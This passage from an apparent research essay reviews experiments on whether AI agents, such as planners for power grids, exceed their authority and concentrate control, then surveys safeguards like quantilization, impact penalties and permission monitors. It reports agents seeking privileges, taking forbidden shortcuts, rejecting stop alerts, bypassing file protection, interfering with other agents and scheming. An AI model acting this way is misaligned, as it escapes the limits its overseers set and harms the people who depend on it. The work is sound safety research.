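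When the fishery could feed everyone, 30 runs reached the end without starvation if agents made laws, compared with 21 if they did not. This is weak evidence that self-government helps, because p = 0.21 after correcting for the six comparisons. When the fishery could no longer feed all five agents, almost every run failed with or without laws. Agents often proposed expelling members to reduce demand, then voted the proposals down.

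Rehm also let a single agent enact laws without a vote in this severe shortage. Six of 40 runs then avoided starvation, compared with one of 40 under majority rule. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062), and the single rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the majorities had. Two other changes worked better, with 11 successes each: letting the agents reason for longer before proposing and voting, and giving the group a reserve of 100 units. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five members. The reserve mostly removed the reason to exclude anyone, and more spare capacity in a grid would similarly give a planner less reason to take control.

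The finding most relevant to central control is that agents were far more willing to expel a member when the expulsion was delayed and the ballot named nobody. Rehm varied when one expulsion law would take effect. When it would expel an agent immediately and the ballot named that agent, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only if a condition was met in a later round, and the ballot named nobody, 54.7% were in favour. The voters had not overlooked the clause, since two thirds of them mentioned the removal when they explained their votes on the delayed version. Hiding the name of an agent who would be expelled immediately raised approval only to 15%, so the delay seems to have mattered more than the missing name.

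A planner or its owner could ask forty utilities to approve a transfer of authority in either form. The proposal might be that headquarters takes over Milltown's switches tonight, or that any utility with more than 200 hours of outages next year hands its switches to headquarters. The second version names no utility and may look like a sensible precaution, but after a bad winter it could transfer more control than the first. Human boards may not vote as these AI agents did. If they vote the same way, step 5 of the argument becomes easier, because the planner would not need to seize control that its members had already agreed to give up.

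### Separated powers in simulated governments

Constitutions usually divide power between branches so that each can check the others. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested whether this works when AI agents play government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. It compared three invented systems. One concentrated executive power and planned the economy centrally, another separated the branches of a federal government, and the third combined an elected parliament with a mixed economy and formal roles for labour organizations. Another language model read the transcripts and flagged corruption and other abuses. A run counted as a failure if it contained at least one sufficiently serious abuse.

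| Model | Concentrated power | Separated branches | Parliament and mixed economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 8 runs failed | 9 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Four Qwen models | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

Separating the branches did not reliably help. Claude failed more often in the federal system than in the one with concentrated power, though a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the two systems were equally prone to abuse. The mixed system did best with both Claude and GPT-5 mini. But the three systems differ in many ways, including the number of institutions and how they run the economy, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

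Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the model, as long as the model does not fail almost every time. That exception covers most of the models they tested. The Qwen models failed in nearly every run, whatever the structure of government, so across all six models the choice of model looks at least as important.

The scoring rule also makes failure rates sensitive to small errors. The main results cover 180 runs, and the study judged 28,112 transcript segments, or roughly 150 per run. If the judge wrongly flagged one innocent segment in 200, it would mark more than half of all clean runs as failures. Human readers agreed with most of the judge's flags in a sample of 200 segments, but that sample is too small to rule out such a low error rate. The researchers also say that simple safeguards, such as a written ban on bribes and collusion, helped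 in some settings, but they give no results for that comparison and list the relevant planned tests as not run.

If a utility gives AI agents the titles of regulator, auditor and operator, that does not by itself make them check one another. Human institutions with those roles have staff who can lose their jobs, answer to courts that can compel evidence, and are watched by journalists who want a story. The simulated institutions had none of these constraints.

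### From the games to a power grid

These simulations are better evidence of how outcomes differ between conditions than of how often AI systems would fail in practice. The same models, with the same pool and payoffs, did much worse when Borah lifted the cap on one agent, and the direction of that effect could well hold elsewhere. But Borah's figures do not imply that an AI system given unlimited control of a grid would ruin it in 40 of 55 cases. The figures also go out of date quickly. Of the studies that used language models, only *The Delegation Dilemma* tested any from the GPT-6 generation, and the gap between Luna and Sol suggests that newer models may behave differently under identical rules.

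Some differences between infrastructure and these games would leave a real centre less restrained than the simulated ones, and others would leave it more restrained. Leaving a grid is much harder, because a town that dislikes its operator cannot move its wires, so exit should restrain a real centre less. But real centres also face regulators, contracts and engineers who can refuse an order. The commons games also leave out the main argument for central control, which is that a grid operator that can see every line can prevent overloads that no single utility could. A king who moves last in those games contributes nothing to the pool.

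All five studies also set the centre's powers in advance or let agents compete for them under fixed rules. None gave an AI planner a goal for a whole network, left local operators in charge, and recorded whether the planner tried to change that. The studies therefore provide evidence about what happens once somebody has control, but hardly any about whether a planner would seek it, which is step 4. None of them varied the breadth of the mandate either.

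A more relevant test would put the planner in a realistic model of a power network, so that the same physical limits applied whoever was in charge. Fernández Salguero proposes much of the necessary design, though for economic simulations: every arrangement faces the same technology, each party sees only what it would see in reality, and an independent team writes some of the test cases after the designers have finished. A utility could replay its last ten years of storms in this model, letting the planner advise in some runs and command in others, and varying the breadth of its mandate. The utility would need to count outages, how often the planner overruled a local crew, how often the crew turned out to be right, and how many switches the crew could still operate at the end.

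## Experiments on whether AI agents exceed their authority

In most of those simulations, researchers either gave the centre its power in advance or told agents to maximize their own payoff. Other experiments give an AI agent an ordinary job and record whether it does more than the job allows. They provide evidence on step 4, whether a planner would pursue control, and step 5, whether its training would stop it. In nearly all of them, the agents work on computer systems instead of power grids, where they run commands, edit files and spend budgets.

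### How often agents gather power

The theorems about power suggest that an agent with an unrelated goal may still gather access and resources. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for this by making seven models administrators of an isolated Linux computer. Each run was one long conversation with ten tasks, such as stopping the program that used the most processing power. The agents could finish every task without gaining extra power, but they had chances to gain some. For example, an agent asked to secure the login system could also give itself permanent access.

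The researchers varied whether they threatened to terminate an agent that passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they warned it that reviewers would look for shortcuts. They ran each model ten times in each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Another AI system read the logs and flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags. After this correction, the rates differed considerably between models.

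| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate may reflect confusion more than ambition. The model could see the names of later tasks and often started the next one without being asked, guessing what it required. The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate, which was 1.00% with the threat alone and 2.00% with neither the threat nor the warning.

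To check the scoring, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to continue despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant power-seeking. Its accuracy on subtle cases is less certain, because people read only a sample of the 2,749 tasks it had cleared. If 1% of those tasks were missed cases, the true total would be about 67 instead of 40.

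The power-seeking rate also leaves out refusals to stop. The researchers sometimes sent an agent a security alert that told it to abandon its task and included a code mentioned in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs because it considered the order unverified. Some suspicion is sensible because attackers can forge such messages, but an engineer who needs to stop a grid planner at once may not have time to convince it that the order is genuine.

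*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and many of the shortcuts involved acquiring resources or avoiding a shutdown. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can reduce the team's usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Software scored each run mainly by checking the final state of the computer, so the scores depended little on interpreting the agent's motives.

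The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, so a different choice of tasks could have given a very different overall rate.

### When the permitted route is not enough

*Instrumental Choices* ran every task in eight versions, most of which changed one feature at a time. In the basic version, where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, the agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs (1.9%).

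| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot finish the task | +15.7 percentage points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague about the shortcut | +4.8 |
| Success is described as critical | 0.0 |
| The stakes are also described as existential | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs in which agents took the shortcut to 37 of 210. In the credits task, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after trying the approved steps, so it took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall but left the task unfinished and reported that it needed approval. Like GPT-5.5, most agents did not take the shortcut, and more than four fifths of runs ended without it even with the procedure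 blocked.

The reported differences imply that 18 of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% figure were not disobedience, because they occurred in versions where the rules permitted the shortcut. In those versions, agents used the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped and in less than 1% when it did not. This supports the view that they took it because it was useful, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of long-term plans against their users.

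Failed attempts similarly affect which tools agents choose. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broader ones. The researchers sometimes made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted a case against the agent if it used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

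Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after two in 35. This scoring is strict, since the agents had permission to use all six tools and a person who had seen two fail might reasonably stop looking for a third.

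DeepSeek-V3.2 had its highest rate, 46.4%, in the infrastructure category, compared with 25% to 35% in the others. That category covers cloud services, connected devices and security operations, not public utilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that models treat broad powers as a normal response to faults in such systems. Grid engineers also deal with faults routinely, so models could do the same when managing power grids.

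Power-seeking was more common in harder tasks in *SysAdmin* too. The rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in tasks of five or fewer, though confusion in the Gemini model may explain part of the difference.

These findings suggest that goals with no point of completion are dangerous. An agent that can complete its task with its permitted tools has little reason to look beyond them. A planner told to keep outages as low as possible never completes its task, so its situation always resembles the blocked version. A planner told to meet a reliability standard would be in that situation only when it could not meet the standard.

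### Oversteps that bring no power

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents take unauthorized actions, a broader category than power-seeking. Its test, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 real cases of such actions. In one task based on these cases, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. The researchers expanded the cases into 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare, and ran four recent models on each. Every task came with a list of actions that counted as unauthorized. An AI judge decided whether the agent had taken any of them, and a human reviewer agreed with the judge in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

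The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, how long it reasoned and the software that ran it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% when exceeding authorization would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. In 87 matched pairs, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs with a benign pressure and 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction planted by an outsider. A benign pressure might be an approved procedure with tedious extra steps, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user asked about, or a colleague without authority who makes the extra action sound reasonable. Grid operators meet all of these in normal work, so a utility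 that tested its planner only against attackers would miss much of the problem.

Agents that asked their user a question before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps, because a more cautious agent may both ask more and do less. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after the first overstep.

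The 19.2% overstep rate here is compatible with the 1.82% power-seeking rate in *SysAdmin* because exceeding instructions is a much broader category than seeking power. An agent that deletes old newsletters when its user asked only for suggestions has exceeded its instructions, but it has gained no access, money or protection from being switched off. If one overstep in ten brought such a gain, a 19.2% overstep rate would mean a power-seeking rate of about 1.9%. Nobody has measured this share, and the tasks also differ. Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known way of overstepping and left the unauthorized action technically possible, so their rate probably overstates how often agents overstep in everyday use. But they counted only the actions on their lists, so they may have missed other oversteps.

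An AI planner that exceeds its authority could centralize control of a grid even if it gains no new powers or access. For example, a planner that reconnects a street itself, when it should have proposed this to the local crew, has made the crew's decision for them. If that happened often and nobody objected, the crew might stop making such decisions.

### What changes when the instructions change

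A few experiments change the wording of an agent's instructions but keep its tools the same. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pairs of programming tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was permitted to do. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder that also contains the only backup of some important passwords. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, determined whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

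Removing the passage raised the overstep rate with all three models tested: from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller, only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6, in a larger set of tasks where the researchers also varied four other features. The larger figures come from 76 tasks that the researchers chose by hand, so they are best read as the effect on tasks where the limits are especially easy to misjudge.

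The software around the model made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and 1.1% when it ran in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. A utility that bought a planner based on its model's test results could therefore see very different behaviour once a vendor installs it in different software.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave three models the opening parts of 100 real programming sessions to continue. The agents bypassed write protection on a file they needed to change in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. Adding a written rule against this reduced the count to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13 for Kimi K3. The results without the rule suggest that many agents treat a technical barrier as a fault to repair unless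 someone tells them it is deliberate.

In another of their tests, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits affected only comments or notes. A grid planner that behaved the same way could switch a line when an engineer had only asked why it was overloaded.

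Developers report similar behaviour outside experiments, but do not give a rate. Lim and Neo cite Moonshot's description of Kimi K3 as excessively proactive when a user's intent is unclear, and OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond a user's authorization to keep a task running. They also quote Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5 made rare attempts to get round restrictions to achieve a user's goal.

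Prompts that urge initiative can have stronger effects. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report published alongside the model, described scenarios in which users were committing serious wrongdoing and the model had access to a command line. If its instructions included something like "take initiative", the model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. *Instrumental Choices* also describes a March 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues, which found little scheming (covertly pursuing aims that an agent's overseers would reject) in realistic settings but high sensitivity to prompt passages that encouraged agency.

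*SchemeArena* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of the goal itself. It added an explicit long-term goal to an agent's prompt, and scheming rates rose sharply, to between 74% and 81% across four models. Adding pressure as well made little further difference. *Instrumental Choices* likewise found that describing success as critical had no effect. All four models in *SchemeArena* are old, and the most recent Claude among them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison is still relevant to time limits, because a mandate to improve a network over many years gives a planner a long-term goal, while an order for tomorrow's schedule does not.

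### When a person asks for the power

In the version of the argument where people take control, the planner only has to help them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refused written requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to gain power at someone else's expense. In that last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when an individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would.

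Many people seek power legitimately, for example by competing for a promotion, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault. Each request was a single message, and an AI judge counted partial help as help. Even so, most models would probably help a minister move the powers of forty utilities to a central office, so refusals would do little to prevent this kind of centralization.

### The missing experiment

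None of these studies varies the breadth of a mandate over infrastructure, and no published experiment appears to have done so. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in local electricity networks, lists earlier tests of agents on grids and in control rooms. In one, testers posing as attackers used a series of messages to make AI agents running a simulated nuclear control room lose critical safety functions. The paper does not describe any of the tests as varying the breadth of the agents' goal.

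The technical parts of such an experiment already exist. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that repairs faults on a simulated network by adjusting generators, switching lines or cutting some customers' demand. After each step it recalculates the power flows, and it stops once all voltages and line loads are within their limits, or when it runs out of attempts. Researchers could give the same agent the same tools but replace this bounded goal with an open-ended one, such as making outages as rare as possible.

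To test breadth properly, researchers could write a broad and a narrow version of each of a mandate's five dimensions and run all 32 combinations in the storm simulation proposed earlier. The agent's actual access to switches would have to stay the same throughout. Otherwise, an agent with a broad mandate might take more control because its software allowed it to.

The experiment would need many runs, because the behaviour may be rare. If agents tried to take control in 2% of runs with a narrow mandate and 5% with a broad one, researchers would need about 590 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Running each of the 32 combinations 37 times would give 1,184 runs. Each of the five dimensions would be broad in half of them and narrow in the other half, so the same runs could test all five. The experiment would need more runs than this,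 though, because runs based on the same storm would tend to resemble each other.

Two extra conditions would make the results easier to interpret. In the first, central control would not reduce outages, so any benefit to reliability could not explain why agents still sought it. In the second, the mandate would explicitly include taking over from local operators, to check that the scoring could detect attempts to do so.

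The scoring should also count any advice that would move decisions to the centre, including requests for more authority after a storm.

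## Narrowing the mandate as a safeguard

Scoping means limiting a mandate's goal, side effects, permissions, territory or duration. A utility could apply each of these limits to the order "keep outages as low as possible".

| Limit | Rewritten order |
|---|---|
| Capped goal | "Keep outages below 90 minutes per customer per year. If the permitted measures cannot achieve this, report the shortfall and stop." |
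| Penalty on side effects | "Reduce outages, but count each decision you take from a local crew as 500 customer-hours of lost supply." |
| Limited permissions | "Reduce outages by proposing switching plans. Local crews operate the switches." |
| Limited territory | "Reduce outages in the northern district, without sending neighbouring grids more power than they have agreed to carry." |
| Expiry date | "Reduce outages until 31 March, then return all credentials and settings to the district control rooms." |

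The capped order includes an instruction to report a shortfall. Without it, a planner that couldn't meet the cap in a stormy year would have much the same reason to look for extra powers as a planner with no cap. In the workplace experiments, agents took far more shortcuts when they couldn't finish the task by following the official procedure.

A penalty covers only the side effects it lists. For example, a planner that is penalized for overruling a crew can still advise the utility to disband that crew without penalty. An expiry date works only if the utility can withdraw the credentials and the district control rooms still have staff who can take over.

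Caps and penalties also depend on training, because they restrain the planner only if it has learned the goal the utility wrote. But a planner without the credential for a system can't operate that system, whatever its goal.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Some researchers have tried to make optimizers less extreme without listing everything they must not do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such method, quantilization. MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market whether or not this causes a crash.

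A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which describes how often people ordinarily take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of these at random in the ordinary proportions. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, no action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as usual. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

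expected harm ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected harm.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the plans operators ordinarily make for a storm night locks local crews out of their switches, and that these plans score best.

| Fraction kept, q | Highest possible chance of a lockout |
|---|---|
| 100% (plain imitation) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

Quantilization has a planner choose at random from the top-scoring fraction q of plans in a base distribution, such as the plans a utility ordinarily makes. A lockout is then at most 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, even if nobody thought of lockouts in advance. A smaller q produces higher scores but weaker protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but leaves open where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. If 5% of a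 utility's ordinary plans already move some decision to headquarters, and those plans score well, a planner with q = 10% could choose such a plan half the time. Quantilization therefore protects much better against rare, drastic acts than against a gradual centralization that people have already begun.

Choosing at random does not by itself reduce power-seeking, and the theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also cover quantilizers. In the substation example, a planner that treats all four outcomes as equally ordinary and picks at random from the best two still takes control 75% of the time, averaged over random goals. But if operators ordinarily take control only 1% of the time, a planner with q = 1/2 does so at most 2% of the time.

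The bound also weakens when the planner makes a series of separate choices. Suppose taking over a district requires five steps, and operators take each one on 10% of nights for unrelated reasons. The chance that operators take all five together is one in 100,000. A planner that applies q = 10% to each step separately could be certain to take all five. Carey avoids this by treating a whole course of action as one choice, but a utility has few records of complete ten-year plans to use as a base.

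The guarantee is also weaker if the score omits benefits as well as harms, because unrecorded benefits in some ordinary plans can offset serious harm in others when the omissions are averaged. If k is the average net harm that the score misses in ordinary plans, and c is the largest benefit it misses in any plan, the quantilizer's true performance could fall short of its score by as much as k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With k = 1 hour and q = 10%, the shortfall is at most 10 hours if c is zero, but could reach 28 hours if c is 2 hours.

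Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the stated goal differed from the real one. In a pinball game, for example, a player could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better on the real goal than an ordinary optimizer in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than plain imitation of people at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. This suggests that most of the protection came from imitating people.

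### Penalizing changes in what the planner can do

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to reach other goals. The designer supplies a set of these auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could collect if it takes action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.

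penalty(s, a) = sum over goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the agent's actual task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale can be the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary goals do not matter. Suppose a planner can either install a battery or take over a town's switches.

| | Do nothing | Install a battery | Take over the switches |
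|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to keep the town supplied | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Ability to shorten repairs | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Ability to cut energy losses | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Penalty ÷ scale | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reward for fewer outages | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted reward with λ = 1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Without the penalty, the planner takes over the switches. It installs the battery instead if λ is between 0.3 and 1.5, and does nothing if λ is higher. Installing the battery also incurs a penalty, although it takes no decision away from anyone.

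Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid puzzles. An agent with the penalty that planned several steps ahead did as well as possible in all five, while an ordinary learning agent did so in only two. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough. A version that did not plan ahead failed a test in which it could disable its off-switch. Shutdown was still a step away, so it seemed to lose almost nothing by doing nothing for one step. At the discount rate used in the experiments, that version's penalty for a change worth 250 was 1.

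Results also depend on the baseline the agent uses to measure change. When the agent compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. A planner with the same baseline might restore a district's supply and then cut it off again. Turner and colleagues solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

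Penalizing a planner for losing abilities as well as gaining them creates a different problem for infrastructure. Once the planner has taken over the switches, it incurs no penalty for keeping them, because it would also keep them by doing nothing. Returning them would incur a penalty because it would reduce the planner's abilities. A planner that took emergency powers during a storm would therefore have a reason to keep them afterwards. The penalty also applies only to changes in the planner's own abilities, not the crew's, so the planner might incur no penalty for advising a town to close its control room.

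Random auxiliary goals are hard to use in more complex settings because the agent needs too much experience to learn how well it could pursue each one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) therefore used a single auxiliary goal, which software derived from random exploration of the game SafeLife. The agent still completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

In a more recent version, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. A utility could use this to protect crews directly, for instance by making one score the number of switches that a crew can still operate. The method also adjusts λ after each action:

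new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harmful actions the utility will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 5% and each harmful action counts as a loss of 1, one harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as one harmless action lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays within α, provided the fallback action is safe. In their tests, weak overseers restrained a stronger programming agent with harmful aims, and the rate of harm came close to α.

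A target rate suits frequent, small errors better than rare disasters. A planner with a 1% target that handles 500 requests a day could make five harmful decisions every day. The adjustment also responds only to harm that people have noticed, and they may take years to notice that decisions have moved to headquarters.

### Permissions that exceed the assignment

Software often gives an agent more permissions than its current task needs. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, argues that this is hard to avoid because assignments can change every hour, while access rights change slowly. During a storm, for example, a grid planner with credentials for a whole region might be responsible for different districts in the morning and the afternoon.

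In one experiment, Kanchi put two AI agents on a simulated security team. Each was responsible for one incident but could technically alter the other's. Both needed the same limited resource, though there was enough time for both to finish. In 40 runs with each model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. In 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs, the other agent missed a deadline it could have met.

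Kanchi then added a monitor that checked every action against the current assignments and blocked any outside them. By design, this stopped all interference, and both agents finished on time in every run. A second defence, in which another AI model judged each action, also stopped all interference, but an agent missed one deadline in 40 Claude runs.

That missed deadline came from a kind of harm that neither defence could detect. An agent could stay within its assignment and still put the other at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of its own work. Similarly, a utility might exaggerate storm damage to get repair crews sooner. Catching the exaggeration requires independent information about the damage, such as sensor readings or an inspection.

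In a second simulation, Kanchi examined when agents interfere. With three models and 52 runs per condition, agents interfered only when their prompt listed interference as an option, even though the tool was always available. When agents also competed for reward and the prompt stated what they would gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across the two settings, although Opus may have recognized that it was being tested.

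The effect of competition complicates the remedy suggested earlier for Soviet-style targets. If each utility's repair deadlines are based on other utilities' records and AI planners run the repairs, each planner has a reason to slow the others down. The experiment also had only two agents with clearly assigned tasks, whereas responsibility for a fault on a line between two districts could be unclear.

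### Measuring the authority a system really has

A system's settings can be a poor guide to what it can do. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, start from a fixed list of outcomes and ask which groups of people and AI agents could bring about each one. They count only groups in which every member is necessary, and calculate three measures:

- System authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
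- Authority separation is the smallest number of participants who must act together, averaged over the achievable outcomes.
- Principal authority is one participant's score. For each outcome, the participant gets 1/d, where d is the size of the smallest such group that includes them, or 0 if there is none. The score is the average over the whole list.

Suppose a utility lists four outcomes: filing a report, changing a generator's output, opening a transmission switch and disconnecting a town. The planner can do the first two alone, needs an engineer's approval for the third, and cannot do the fourth. System authority is 3/4 and authority separation is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33. The planner's score is (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 0)/4, or 0.625. If the utility removed the engineer's approval, system authority would stay at 3/4 but the planner's score would rise to 0.75.

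Chen and colleagues found that switching Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from approval mode to full access raised the number of achievable outcomes only from 597 to 599, out of 599. But the share that the AI could bring about alone rose from 53% to 100%. In another product, OpenCode, a planning mode that restricted file editing left all 537 outcomes achievable because the agent had other routes to them. In Gemini CLI, a planning mode that closed the main route cut the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

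A utility that adds agents does not necessarily add checks. Two planners check each other if both must agree to open a switch, but if either can open it alone, the second planner only adds another way to open it. The measures count a reviewer as a full participant even if it runs the same model as the planner or never refuses anything. They also weight all outcomes equally, so a utility would have to weight its own list of outcomes to reflect that blacking out a city matters more than filing a report.

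### Context, affordances and permissions

A utility can also decide not to use AI for a task. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer a "playbook" for preventing people from losing control of AI systems. They argue that nobody yet knows which capabilities make this possible, so organizations should work on three things they can already change.

The deployment context is a task and its setting. Searching a grid company's archives carries little risk, while operating its switches carries a lot. Stix and colleagues class critical infrastructure as high-stakes because failures there do severe harm and can spread before anyone can respond. Affordances are a system's means of affecting the world, such as a network connection to a circuit breaker. Permissions determine what the system may do with them.

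Removing an affordance, such as a planner's connection to a circuit breaker, usually protects more than withholding permission to use it. Without the connection, the planner cannot open the breaker even if someone sets its permissions wrongly. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and checking how a failure could spread to other systems. They base their playbook on a review of scenarios and on established security practice, and do not test how much each measure reduces risk.

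### Developers' rules and the EU AI Act

AI developers also write limits on scope into the rules for their models. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an agent should keep to an agreed scope that covers its subgoals, acceptable side effects and when to ask for approval. The scope should also have a time limit, after which the agent stops unless someone approves a renewal. OpenAI's models may not pursue computing power, credentials or other resources as ends in themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in details that their instructions omit, while carefully controlling side effects. An agent ordered to keep outages as low as possible would have to fill in nearly all the details itself.

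Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorized ways. Claude must never help with attacks on power grids or water systems, and should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Like Stead and Hobbs, the company worries that AI could replace the people whose cooperation has been needed to seize power. But under the constitution, legitimacy depends partly on whether the process is fair and the power remains accountable, so a minister who asked for help drafting a law to centralize forty utilities would probably meet that standard.

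These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but agents often fell short of this in the experiments in the previous section. The EU AI Act puts legal duties on the companies that make and use AI systems. It classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A planner that operates switches would probably qualify, while one that only ranks maintenance jobs might not.

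The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document its design, keep automatic logs, and let people override or stop it. Companies that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent staff to oversee it. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its maker must report this within two days of learning of it. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the main duties, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

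The act gives companies some reason to keep mandates narrow. It exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A company that repurposes an exempt system for high-risk work takes on the maker's duties. But those duties don't limit how many local decisions a planner may take over.

### Costs and gaps of narrow mandates

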